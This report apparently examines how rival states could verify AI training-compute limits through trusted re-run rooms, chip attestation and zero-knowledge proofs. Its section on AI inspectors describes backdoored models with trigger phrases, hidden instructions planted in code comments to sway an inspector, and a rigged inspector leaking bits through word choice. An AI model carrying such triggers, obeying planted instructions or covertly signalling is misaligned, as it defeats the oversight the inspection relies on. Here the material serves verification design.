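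The room would also hold valuable secrets. An inspector who samples 459 segments has a 99% chance of picking at least one from the last 1% of the run, so the weights of an almost finished model would probably have to enter the room. A developer that would never show its weights to an inspector might hesitate to put them in a building that its rival helped to equip.

The two sides could borrow a precaution from the warhead experiment. In the procedure Philippe and colleagues describe, the host makes more detectors than the test needs. The inspector chooses which to use and can take the others home to examine. The two sides could buy more chips than the cluster needs and let each side take some at random to pull apart, as long as they do so before any secrets enter. Shavit adds that each type of chip may need its own cluster. Google, for example, trains its models on chips of its own design,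 and an inspector who re-ran the work on Nvidia chips would get slightly different numbers.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Even identical chips can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.01. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so the differences grow.

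The cluster therefore has to accept any result within a certain distance of the developer's checkpoint. A larger tolerance fails fewer honest developers but makes forgery easier. If each honest segment has a 0.1% chance of falling outside the tolerance, a developer with 459 segments has a 37% chance of at least one failure. To keep that risk at 5%, the false-flag rate in the earlier strike calculation, the chance per segment would have to be about 0.011%. The cluster could run a failed segment again, which helps if the error was random but not if the cluster's chips always round differently from the developer's.

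Researchers have made progress on this since 2025, mostly for models answering questions. That year, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. They found that the server handled questions in batches of varying size, which changed the order in which it added numbers. When they rewrote the software to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

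In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues instead designed a check that tolerates small numerical differences. It could reliably detect from about 300 tokens of output whether a provider had secretly substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. This would help an inspector confirm that chips were serving customers, as the developer declared.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh did it across different types of Nvidia chip by recording how the first chip rounded certain numbers and making the second round them the same way. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as the 70-billion-parameter example. Until somebody does this for very large models, inspectors of a frontier training run will probably have to accept results that match only within a tolerance.

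### AI inspectors

A trusted cluster can check arithmetic, but telling whether a project has crossed some red lines requires judgment. To decide whether a project has begun an "intelligence recursion", an inspector would have to work out how much of the research AI does without human help. Counting operations would not be enough to determine this.

Hendrycks and colleagues would give this job to an AI inspector. It would read the project's code and the commands that staff and software send to the chips. Instead of a bare verdict, it could issue a short report that leaves out the secrets. Human experts would remember what they had read, but the two sides could erase an AI inspector afterwards. They could watch each other wipe or shred all the storage it had used, so that no copy of what it read would remain outside the developer's own files.

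This would ease an old problem in selling information. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, by which point they have it for free.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could verify complex properties of a model without leaking secrets, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

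The two sides would first have to agree on who trains the inspector. The organizations best able to train it are the American and Chinese developers that it would inspect. If each side brought its own AI, they would need a rule for disagreements. If a developer needed a pass from both AIs, its rival's AI could always fail it, and if it needed only one, its own AI could always pass it. The two sides could instead commit to an exact copy of a model whose weights are public, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behavior. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Someone with influence over the inspector's training could similarly make it pass any project whose code contained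 a certain phrase.

The two sides could test the inspector on projects with planted violations. If it caught all 300 violations in a random sample, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. A developer determined to cheat would look for a kind the test didn't cover. The developer controls what the inspector reads, so it could leave out incriminating files or hide instructions to the AI in the comments of its code. Both sides need a copy of the inspector to trust it, and the developer could use its copy to try thousands of ways to disguise a violation in private until one passed.

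Erasing the inspector also means that nobody can question it later about a verdict that looks wrong. The developer could keep the files it showed the inspector, along with a commitment to them, so that the two sides could repeat the inspection with a fresh copy of the AI. The files would stay in the developer's possession throughout.

### What repeated verdicts reveal

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. The weights in the example take up 140 gigabytes, or about 1.1 trillion bits, so a rival couldn't collect them from verdicts. A smaller secret, such as the total compute used in a training run, can leak if the rival may choose its own thresholds. Suppose it knows that a run took less than 10^25 FLOP. It asks whether the run took less than half of that, then halves the remaining range with each further question. After ten questions it knows the total to within about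 10^22 FLOP. If the agreement fixes one threshold, the rival learns nothing new by asking again about the same run.

Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some tests secret so that developers can't prepare for them, but the rival could also misuse a secret test to learn about the model's design. For instance, the program could output "fail" whenever the model has more than 100 layers, which would also make a compliant developer look like a violator. Developers therefore have to read every program before it runs on their secrets. The two sides could still keep some surprise by agreeing on a long list of tests and letting the inspector choose among them after the developer has committed to its transcript. Marleau and colleagues considered this kind of late choice one of the main strengths of the warhead test.

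The time the cluster takes to finish may also leak information about the model's size, so the two sides should release the verdict at a time set in advance. A written report from an AI inspector is riskier than a bare verdict, because a rigged inspector could choose between two synonyms at 200 places in the text and so smuggle out 200 bits, enough for several training settings.

A developer would want to see the verdict first, as the host does in Glaser and Goldston's scheme, in case something has gone wrong. But if the developer then refused to release the verdict, the rival would guess that it had failed, so the two sides would do better to agree beforehand on how many repeats to allow. The test in the strike calculation misses 20% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers. If a developer may take it twice and needs to pass only once, and errors in the two attempts are independent,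 the test wrongly flags only 0.25% of compliant developers but misses 36% of violators. A moderately worried rival, with a starting suspicion of 30%, would then expect to lose 1.34 by waiting after a pass, compared with 2 by striking, so it could allow the second attempt and still hold back.

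## Computer chips that sign records of their own use

To re-run segments in a trusted room, a developer has to bring in checkpoints of its model. If its chips signed a record of their work during training, the weights could stay in the data center and only a short signed statement would need to leave. Many processors on sale can already produce such statements, called attestations. Cloud companies offer them so that customers can check what software is running on a rented machine.

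### One attestation from start to finish

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system that attests to the training and testing of language models. It runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, which both support confidential computing. This set of features separates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, so that the machine's owner cannot read or change them with ordinary software. An attested training run goes roughly as follows:

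1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The developer loads the training software into a protected area of the Intel processor. Before the software starts, the processor takes a digital fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
3. The H100 supplies its own signed statement about its settings and its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. The two chips exchange data over an encrypted connection.
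4. The training software takes fingerprints of the data, the settings and the model's design. It then trains the model and takes a fingerprint of the finished weights.
5. The Intel processor combines these fingerprints in a report, along with a random number that the inspector chose, and signs it.
6. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and uses the random number to make sure that the report is new. The inspector then compares the measurements with reference values for the approved software and firmware.

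If the developer loads altered software, the measurement won't match the reference value.

The training data are often too large for the protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the developer could change them after the software had taken their fingerprint. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore fingerprint each record at the moment the software reads it. Training software usually reads records in random order, so they multiply the fingerprints together, which gives the same result in any order. Three records with the fingerprints 3, 5 and 7 always give 105. (The real numbers have hundreds of digits.)

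The inspector receives only fingerprints but could still work out the contents of a short file from them. If a file contained ten settings with ten plausible values each, the inspector could calculate the fingerprints of all 10 billion combinations and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it prevents this.

A more serious problem is that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Somebody has to read the training code, which the developer wants to protect. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that auditors would examine detailed logs by hand in early versions. Later versions could automate the check and sign a certificate that the run had passed, without revealing the details.

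### The cost in computing time

Taking fingerprints and signing reports add little to training time. In *Laminator* (2024), Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues attested to the training of small models, with up to about 15 million parameters, on an Intel processor without an AI chip. This added at most 0.32% to the running time. Chantasantitam and colleagues then tested larger models on the H100.

| Task | Added time, data in protected memory | Added time, data on disk |
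|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 124 million parameters | 0.014% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing those models on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing a dataset for training | 0.4% | 38% |

With the data on disk, fingerprinting each record took about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the task. Training took 43 milliseconds of computing per record and data preparation only 4, so the same delay slowed data preparation proportionally much more. Larger models need more computing per record, so their training overhead should be smaller. Even at 5.6% overhead, attestation would add only about $600,000 to the $11 million training run in the earlier example.

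These figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself, and they come from a single H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of training on many machines to future work.

### From approved software to a signed total

Approved software on one machine could count its operations and include the total in its report. But a frontier training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a signed report from each chip would not show which chips worked on the same model.

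Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small secure computer, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip or group of chips. In their most robust design, all data entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, so the inspector has less need to understand or trust the chip's internal workings. The design belongs to a family of proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned.

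The guarantee processor first needs a count of the chip's operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find faults in software. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers these counters the weakest option against a determined cheat. The guarantee processor could also get the count from the instructions sent to the chip, or estimate it from the chip's power use.

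The two sides would have to agree on what to count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. If they do this throughout the model, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter and token instead of the 6 assumed by the usual formula. A counter would then show 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the example run instead of 6.3 × 10^24. If the same model were trained on 20 trillion tokens, the counter would show a total above the threshold of 10^25 even though the usual formula gives one below it.

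The system also has to establish which chips are working together. Each guarantee processor would encrypt outgoing data and give the key only to chips on a declared list, so other chips could not read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fastest connections to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own, and encrypting traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

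Adding up the counts is difficult because the same operations can be counted twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of chip A, which performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, the count reaches 5,000, although the chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

Attaching a list to the data, with a separate entry for each chip, prevents double counting. For example, chip A might get back a list with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. It keeps the highest figure for each chip, so the total stays at 3,000 however often the data go back and forth. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. A full record of the instructions would be much larger, growing by about a gigabyte every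 second for 100,000 chips.

A developer could still report one long run as several short ones, by loading a partly trained model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would switch the chips off before each run to clear their memory, and log a fingerprint of any large amount of data brought in from outside. An auditor would then either check where the data came from or confirm that it was several months old. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, they calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 this way. An honest developer continuing to train an old model could avoid the wait by supplying the signed list from the earlier run.

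When the finished weights leave the system, the guarantee processor signs the list. Petrie and Aarne describe an option that keeps the exact figures private, in which the processor signs only a certificate that the run met the limit. The total would cover only work that could have influenced the finished model. If the developer had a model write thousands of practice problems and threw most of them away, the work on the discarded ones might not count, so the agreement should state whether it does.

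### What the inspector still learns

Depending on the design, a signed total can come with a good deal of other information:

- which chips took part, and therefore how many
- when the run started and finished
- which version of the approved software the chips used
- a fingerprint of the finished weights, which would let the inspector recognize the model if it later became public

The number of chips and the dates are almost enough to calculate the total computation, because the chips' usual speed is public. A developer that wants to hide the total therefore also has to hide the dates or the number of chips.

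Timing alone can be sensitive. In *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) warn that when research projects share supercomputers, the allocation of computing time, the timing of queued jobs and the saving of checkpoints can reveal how large and urgent a project is. A rival could infer the same things from an AI developer's records.

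The developer could reveal less by stating once every three months, on a fixed date, that every run in the period stayed below the threshold. The inspector would then learn nothing about individual runs, but the rival would hear of a violation up to three months late. That delay may be acceptable for a threshold far below the danger level, but not for one close to it. The inspector would still need a list of the developer's chips to know whether the statement covered all of them.

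### Three ways to build the system

A developer could use the confidential computing features in its existing chips, add secure processors and enclosures to those chips, or wait for new chips with these protections built in. The readiness ratings below are Ansari's. The other figures come from Ansari, Petrie and Aarne, and from the tests described above.

| Route | Readiness | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
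| Features in chips now sold | Commercial version needs engineering work; a version that could resist a state needs research | Available now, with limits on scale | Up to about 6% more training time in tests, plus the cost of confidential computing |
| Secure processors and enclosures added to existing chips | Needs research | 2–4 years if they are easy to install | $10–100 million to develop, plus equipment |
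| New chips with the features built in | Needs research | 3.7–7.9 years in one estimate, 6–8 or more in another | Under 1% of an H100's transistors in one design, plus the redesign |

The existing features are the quickest to use. Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using them to create signed records of how developers train models. In April 2025 Nvidia's version worked only within a single server. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Rubin generation would extend it to a rack of 72 chips, but a run on 10,000 chips would still span 139 racks. Developers can also run software that produces no records, so signed records alone don't stop a violation.

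Retrofitting would suit developers that have already bought their chips, including Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's newest ones. Petrie and Aarne favor putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center, because another manufacturer could replace that card. Their estimates for the separate parts of the project add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Their rough guess is that developers would normally accept a 1–2% increase in costs, or 5% if regulation required it. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1–2% would be $3 million to $6 million.

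The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for a recent Nvidia chip, and ideally it should stay closed for years. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing every chip, but a rack contains more parts that can fail. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 97.5% chance of at least one failure that year. Manufacturers could include spare chips so that nobody has to open the rack for each repair.

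Some proposed enclosures go further and permanently disable the chip if somebody breaks in. Other proposals would require chips to receive regular permission from several governments to keep running. These features could enforce a limit, but Petrie and Aarne say an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for verification. A developer under threat of sabotage has good reason to refuse anything more, because a rival that learned how to trigger the shutdown, or could withhold its permission, could stop a data center without a missile. The rival's cost of striking (K in the earlier calculation) would then fall to almost nothing.

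Building the features into new chips would give the best security and the best access to data. Baker and colleagues also expect it to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. The main disadvantage is the wait. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier training. Ansari assumes slower deployment and estimates six to eight years or more.

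Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. That now looks unlikely. They mention a prototype that measures power use, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attack. Ansari also warns that governments can demand such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Their dominance could end as early as 2032, which is about when the first new chips would be in wide use if work started now.

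### When the developer owns the chips

Chip makers developed confidential computing for the cloud, where customers rent machines that they never touch. It protects a customer's data from other customers and from the cloud company's software. The cloud company possesses the machines, but it would lose its business if customers caught it attacking them.

A developer that wants to deceive an inspector is in a much stronger position because it owns the chips. It or its government can take them apart in private, practice on spares and use specialist laboratories. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated commercial protections of this kind. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their security analysis, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim to protect against sophisticated tampering.

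Ansari divides adversaries into companies, well-funded groups and states. Companies trying to avoid reporting rules would mostly attack the software, and existing protections can in principle stop these attacks. A state could tamper with individual chips, but tampering with thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends the IAEA's standard for nuclear material, which is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find.

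This standard works well against large violations. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to report less than 10^25. It has to hide a sixth of the operations, so it must tamper with at least 1,667 chips, even if each reports zero. An inspector who examines 20 chips at random has a 97% chance of picking at least one of the tampered chips. If the run is only 1% over the threshold, the developer needs to tamper with about 100 chips, and the inspector's chance falls to 18%. A rival that worries about small violations would need to examine more chips or set the threshold lower.

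The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognize tampering and that each key belongs to one known chip. If inspectors accepted a signature from any genuine key, a developer that extracted a single key could use it to sign reports for any number of chips that don't exist. If a register matched every key to a chip in a known place, the developer could use an extracted key to falsify only that chip's share of the total.

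The developer also has to account for chips used to answer customers' questions, which present the same difficulty. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

### Trust in the chip maker

Inspectors can find out if a developer has altered some of its chips, but a weakness that the manufacturer built into every chip is much harder to find. Random sampling doesn't help, because all the chips look the same.

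The inspector's check of the signature also depends on the manufacturer's certificate. Duddu and colleagues describe the manufacturer's key as a "root of trust", so the inspector must rely on it without further proof. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that isn't in any chip and use it to sign false reports. The manufacturer's government could also order it to do this.

An American developer with Nvidia chips would be asking Beijing to rely on a company subject to American law. Beijing would be in much the same position as a rival that suspects the inspector of colluding with the developer. A rival that feared superintelligence could tolerate very little such suspicion.

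A Chinese developer with Nvidia chips might find it easier to convince Washington, but Beijing would worry about what else the chips could do. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches".

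Proposals for signed records often appear alongside proposals for location tracking and remote shutdown. Ansari's review, for example, covers both as well as attestation. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a chip with one of these features had the others too. A device would be easier to defend in Beijing if it could only sign records and outsiders could check that it had no other functions.

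American officials would have similar doubts about Chinese AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei communications equipment for sale, on national security grounds. The US government would be very unlikely to accept Huawei's certificate as proof that a Chinese training run was small.

An open design for the guarantee processor would help with this. It is small and simple compared with an AI chip, so its designers could publish everything without giving away the AI chip's secrets. Both sides could then look for flaws in the plans and scan randomly chosen processors to see whether they match. Factories in more countries could probably make it, since it can be much slower than the chip it monitors.

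Petrie and Aarne also suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing their results. With one from the United States, one from China and one from a third country, a result could be accepted if two of the three processors produced it. Neither the United States nor China could then forge a total or block an honest one alone. But Petrie and Aarne warn that more processors could mean more opportunities for sabotage, if one bad processor could interrupt the chip.

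Both governments also need to supervise the keys. Each could watch the processors being made and publish its own list of the public keys inside them. An inspector would accept a signature only if its key was on both lists, so neither government could add a false key later.

Joint testing is limited because a thorough scan may destroy the processor, leaving only unscanned ones in use. But if the two sides choose the samples at random, they would probably catch a manufacturer that had altered many processors. Baker and colleagues still list a basic step, checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design, as an open research problem. This should be easier for a small processor than for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

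## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An inspector who relies on a signed record has to trust the chip that signed it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector would not need to trust the chip, because the proof can be checked on any computer using published mathematics. The developer could create the proof on its own chips, and the model's weights would never have to enter a shared room.

### What the developer would prove

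Suppose the developer has published commitments to a training procedure, a dataset, the starting weights and the finished model. It now wants to prove that "this committed model came from this committed procedure". Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the properties that such proofs need. For this statement, they mean the following:

- Completeness: if the model did come from the procedure, the developer can produce a proof that an honest inspector accepts.
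- Soundness: if it did not, the developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the inspector accepts, however it tries to cheat.
- Zero knowledge: the inspector learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights, the data or the procedure.

In the strike calculation, a failure of completeness would flag a compliant developer, and a failure of soundness would pass a violator. The test's rates for these errors were 5% and 20%. Cryptographers often aim for an error rate of 1 in 2^128 (a 39-digit number). Most practical systems are sound only against developers with realistic computing power, because a developer with unlimited power could break the commitments.

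Cryptographers show that a proof reveals nothing about a secret by describing a program that can imitate the proof without access to the secret. If nobody can tell the imitation from a real proof, the real proof can't contain anything useful about the secret. The same reasoning applies to the zero-knowledge warhead test, because the inspector could have made up the bubble counts without testing a warhead.

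To prove compliance with a compute limit, the developer also has to add to the statement that the procedure took fewer than, say, 10^25 operations. A valid proof doesn't show that the procedure was a good one. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can bias a model through its choice of random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and still prove that it trained the model correctly. This could undermine a proof that a model is fair, but it matters little for a compute limit, because the seed doesn't change the number of operations.

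### Why proving every step is expensive

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, and each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. To check it, the inspector can pick a random list of 10,000 numbers and multiply C by it, then multiply B by the same list and A by the result. If C is correct, the two answers will match. If C is wrong, they will almost certainly differ. This check takes 300 million multiplications.

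Proof systems for AI use a related technique called sumcheck, and the inspector works with commitments instead of the tables themselves. This keeps the inspector's work small, but the developer has to do far more than it did in the original calculation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a study of proof costs from November, give several reasons:

- AI chips are fast at arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits.
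- The proof has to account for every intermediate result. For one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with 7 billion parameters, these take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, or some 200 times the size of the model.
- The developer has to commit to all these data and move them in and out of the chip's memory.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it is long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. If the developer proves every step, the work of proving also grows with the number of steps.

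*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration on a small neural network. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which merges the proofs of all the training steps so far into one. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved to much larger language models with a system later renamed VeriLoRA. It covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on.

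| System | What each proof covered | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One step for a network with 10 million parameters, 64 examples | Under 1 second | – |
| Kaizen | One step for an image network with 10 million parameters, 16 examples | 22 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one example | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 minutes for commitments | 2–4 seconds |

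The times for zkDL and Kaizen are hard to compare because the networks differ and Kaizen does the extra work of merging proofs. This merging keeps its final proof at 1.36 megabytes, however long the training lasts. Liang and colleagues cite a lower time for Kaizen, about 15 minutes per step.

A large training run has millions of steps, because the developer adjusts the weights after every batch of text. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example trains on 4 million tokens at each step, it needs 3.75 million steps to get through its 15 trillion tokens. Proving those steps one after another would take 157 years at Kaizen's 22 minutes each, even if the model had only 10 million parameters.

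### The 500,000-fold estimate

Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the cost of computing by about 500,000. They had no figure for training, so they used a system called zkLLM, which proves how a finished model processed some text. For a 13-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 chip, zkLLM took 803 seconds. Baker and colleagues assumed that this covered one token. Without a proof, the same kind of chip handled 668 tokens per second in a benchmark, so the overhead was

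803 × 668 ≈ 536,000

According to Xia and colleagues, however, the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. That would lower the overhead to about 260 times, although it is probably higher, since chips can process a long text faster than they can generate one. For VeriLoRA, they put the overhead at about 1,000 times, relative to the training step itself.

This is still far too expensive. The $11 million training run in the example would cost $11 billion with a 1,000-fold overhead and $5.5 trillion with a 500,000-fold overhead.

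Baker and colleagues also found that the existing systems did not hide the model's architecture. With zkDL, for instance, the two sides agree in advance on the network's structure and the number of training steps. An inspector who knows the numbers of parameters and tokens can calculate the training compute with the usual formula, so little of the total would remain secret.

### Committing first and proving a sample later

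In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way around both problems. The developer would commit to its results during training and later prove that a random sample of them was correct. Shavit's scheme for trusted rooms also relies on samples, but here the developer re-runs them on its own chips and the inspector receives only a proof. The procedure has seven steps:

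1. Before training, the developer writes a specification, which is an exact description of one training step. It includes the model's layers, the number formats and the order in which the chips add numbers. The developer publishes a commitment to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights, together with a public limit such as 10^25 FLOP.
2. The inspector picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the specification.
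3. During training, the chips take fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the fingerprints in a chain, so that it can't change or reorder them later.
4. Network taps take their own fingerprints of the data passing between servers. Secure network cards could do the same job with weaker guarantees.
5. The inspector signs the end of the chain to freeze it, and only then reveals the random number that selects the samples. The inspector committed to this number before training began, so neither side can adjust the selection.
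6. For each sample, the developer loads saved weights, repeats the step and proves that the results match the published fingerprints. If the data passed between servers, they must match the taps' fingerprints too.
7. Each proof also carries a running count of training compute and confirms that the count is below the public limit.

The taps stop the developer from inventing a run. Without them, it could train one model and publish consistent fingerprints for another, smaller one.

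The developer organizes the fingerprints in a structure called a Merkle tree. It takes a fingerprint of each number in a table, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains, which it publishes. To prove later that a particular number was in a table of a billion, it needs only about 30 fingerprints from the tree instead of the whole table.

The specification stays private. The inspector sees its fingerprint and a public proof-checking program that is the same for every model. A developer can therefore prove that it followed its specification without revealing how its model works.

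Storage is a practical difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from the last 100 steps, which would take 14 terabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model but cover only 42 seconds of training on 10,000 chips. Keeping the weights from all 3.75 million steps would take 525 petabytes. To answer questions about the whole run, the developer would instead have to save occasional checkpoints and repeat the training from the nearest one. This works only if the developer can reproduce every number exactly.

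### The running counter

The counter works out the compute for each step from the specification and adds it to the previous total. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each step adds

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^6) = 1.68 × 10^18 FLOP

After 3.75 million steps, the total is 6.3 × 10^24, the same as the usual formula gives for the whole run.

| Steps completed | Training tokens | Counter (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
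| 1 | 4 million | 1.68 × 10^18 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 trillion | 1.68 × 10^24 |
| 3,750,000 | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 5,952,380 | 23.8 trillion | Just under 10^25 |

One more step would take the counter past 10^25, and the developer could no longer produce a valid proof. Including the count in a proof takes one addition and one comparison, so it adds almost no computation.

The developer proves only the sampled steps. For the rest, the counter relies on the chain having one link per step and on every step following the specification. A developer could try to underreport its compute in three ways.

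If the developer trained a larger model than it specified, the Merkle tree of the starting weights would have the wrong shape, and the developer would fail the first time the inspector asked to see a weight in it. If the developer ran extra steps, the taps would count more exchanges between servers than the chain has links.

A developer could also train on more data than it committed to. If it declared 15 trillion tokens, it would need nearly 1.6 times that much data to exceed 10^25 FLOP. About 37% of the training would then use undeclared text, and ten random checks would have a 99% chance of catching this. If the developer used only 10% more data than it declared, the inspector would need 49 checks for the same chance of catching it.

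Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Proving 500 to 1,000 complete training steps would cost $7 million to $14 million. A compute limit is therefore much cheaper to check than a rule about exactly how the developer trained its model. Both approaches cover only the run that the developer committed to, so any other run would go uncounted.

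### The 4,605 samples

Even one training step involves too much arithmetic to prove in full. The inspector therefore picks 4,605 random entries from the result of each table multiplication, and the proof recalculates only those. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 happen to be correct is

0.99^4,605 ≈ 8 × 10^−21

This is less than 1 in 10^20. The same formula applies to sampling segments in a trusted room, where 459 samples gave 99% confidence. Sampling reduces the computation needed to prove a step by a factor of roughly 100,000.

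The random-list check described earlier would take even less computation, but it could reject a correct C because of how AI chips round numbers. Multiplying C by the list involves different additions from multiplying by B and then A, so the two results are rounded differently. Most earlier systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the original calculation, so they recalculate each sampled entry in the same order and with the same rounding as the chip.

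The figure of 1 in 10^20 applies to a single table in which at least 1% of the entries are wrong. If only one entry in a million is wrong, an inspector who samples 4,605 entries will find an error less than 0.5% of the time. The inspector also has to pick a false step to check. If 1% of all steps are false and the inspector checks 1,000, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 23,000.

The chance of finding a single false step among 3.75 million is much lower, at 1 in 3,750. A developer could hide a month of extra training in that step, much as it could hide a month between two of Shavit's checkpoints. The taps would then have to detect the extra traffic.

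### Measured and estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured one of the main overheads. A developer can answer the inspector's challenges only if its chips produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a step. Enforcing this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips added 1.6% to the training time when the model processed 2,048 tokens of text at once, 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. The other figures, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million, are projections.

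| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured, on the smaller model |
| Fingerprints during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes better software |
| Proofs in answer to challenges | About 0.3% | Estimate from assumed proving speeds |
| Total | About 2–10% | Sum of the above |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast made in June 2026 |

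Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the total as a single-digit percentage, although their upper estimates add up to 10%. For the $11 million run in the example, 2–10% would be $220,000 to $1.1 million, which a developer that feared a strike costing billions would willingly pay.

The overhead could be higher at the largest scale. Developers often split each table multiplication among the chips in a server, which the test did not do. Existing software can make the exchanges between those chips repeatable, but it reduces their speed by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this could add 6–10% to training time, and they propose writing new software to avoid it. Longer texts would also increase the overhead if the trend in their measurements continues.

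They say their overhead is about five orders of magnitude lower than Baker and colleagues' estimate. That estimate was too high if zkLLM's 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, which would explain part of the difference. The rest comes mainly from proving a sample instead of everything, so the two figures are for different levels of certainty.

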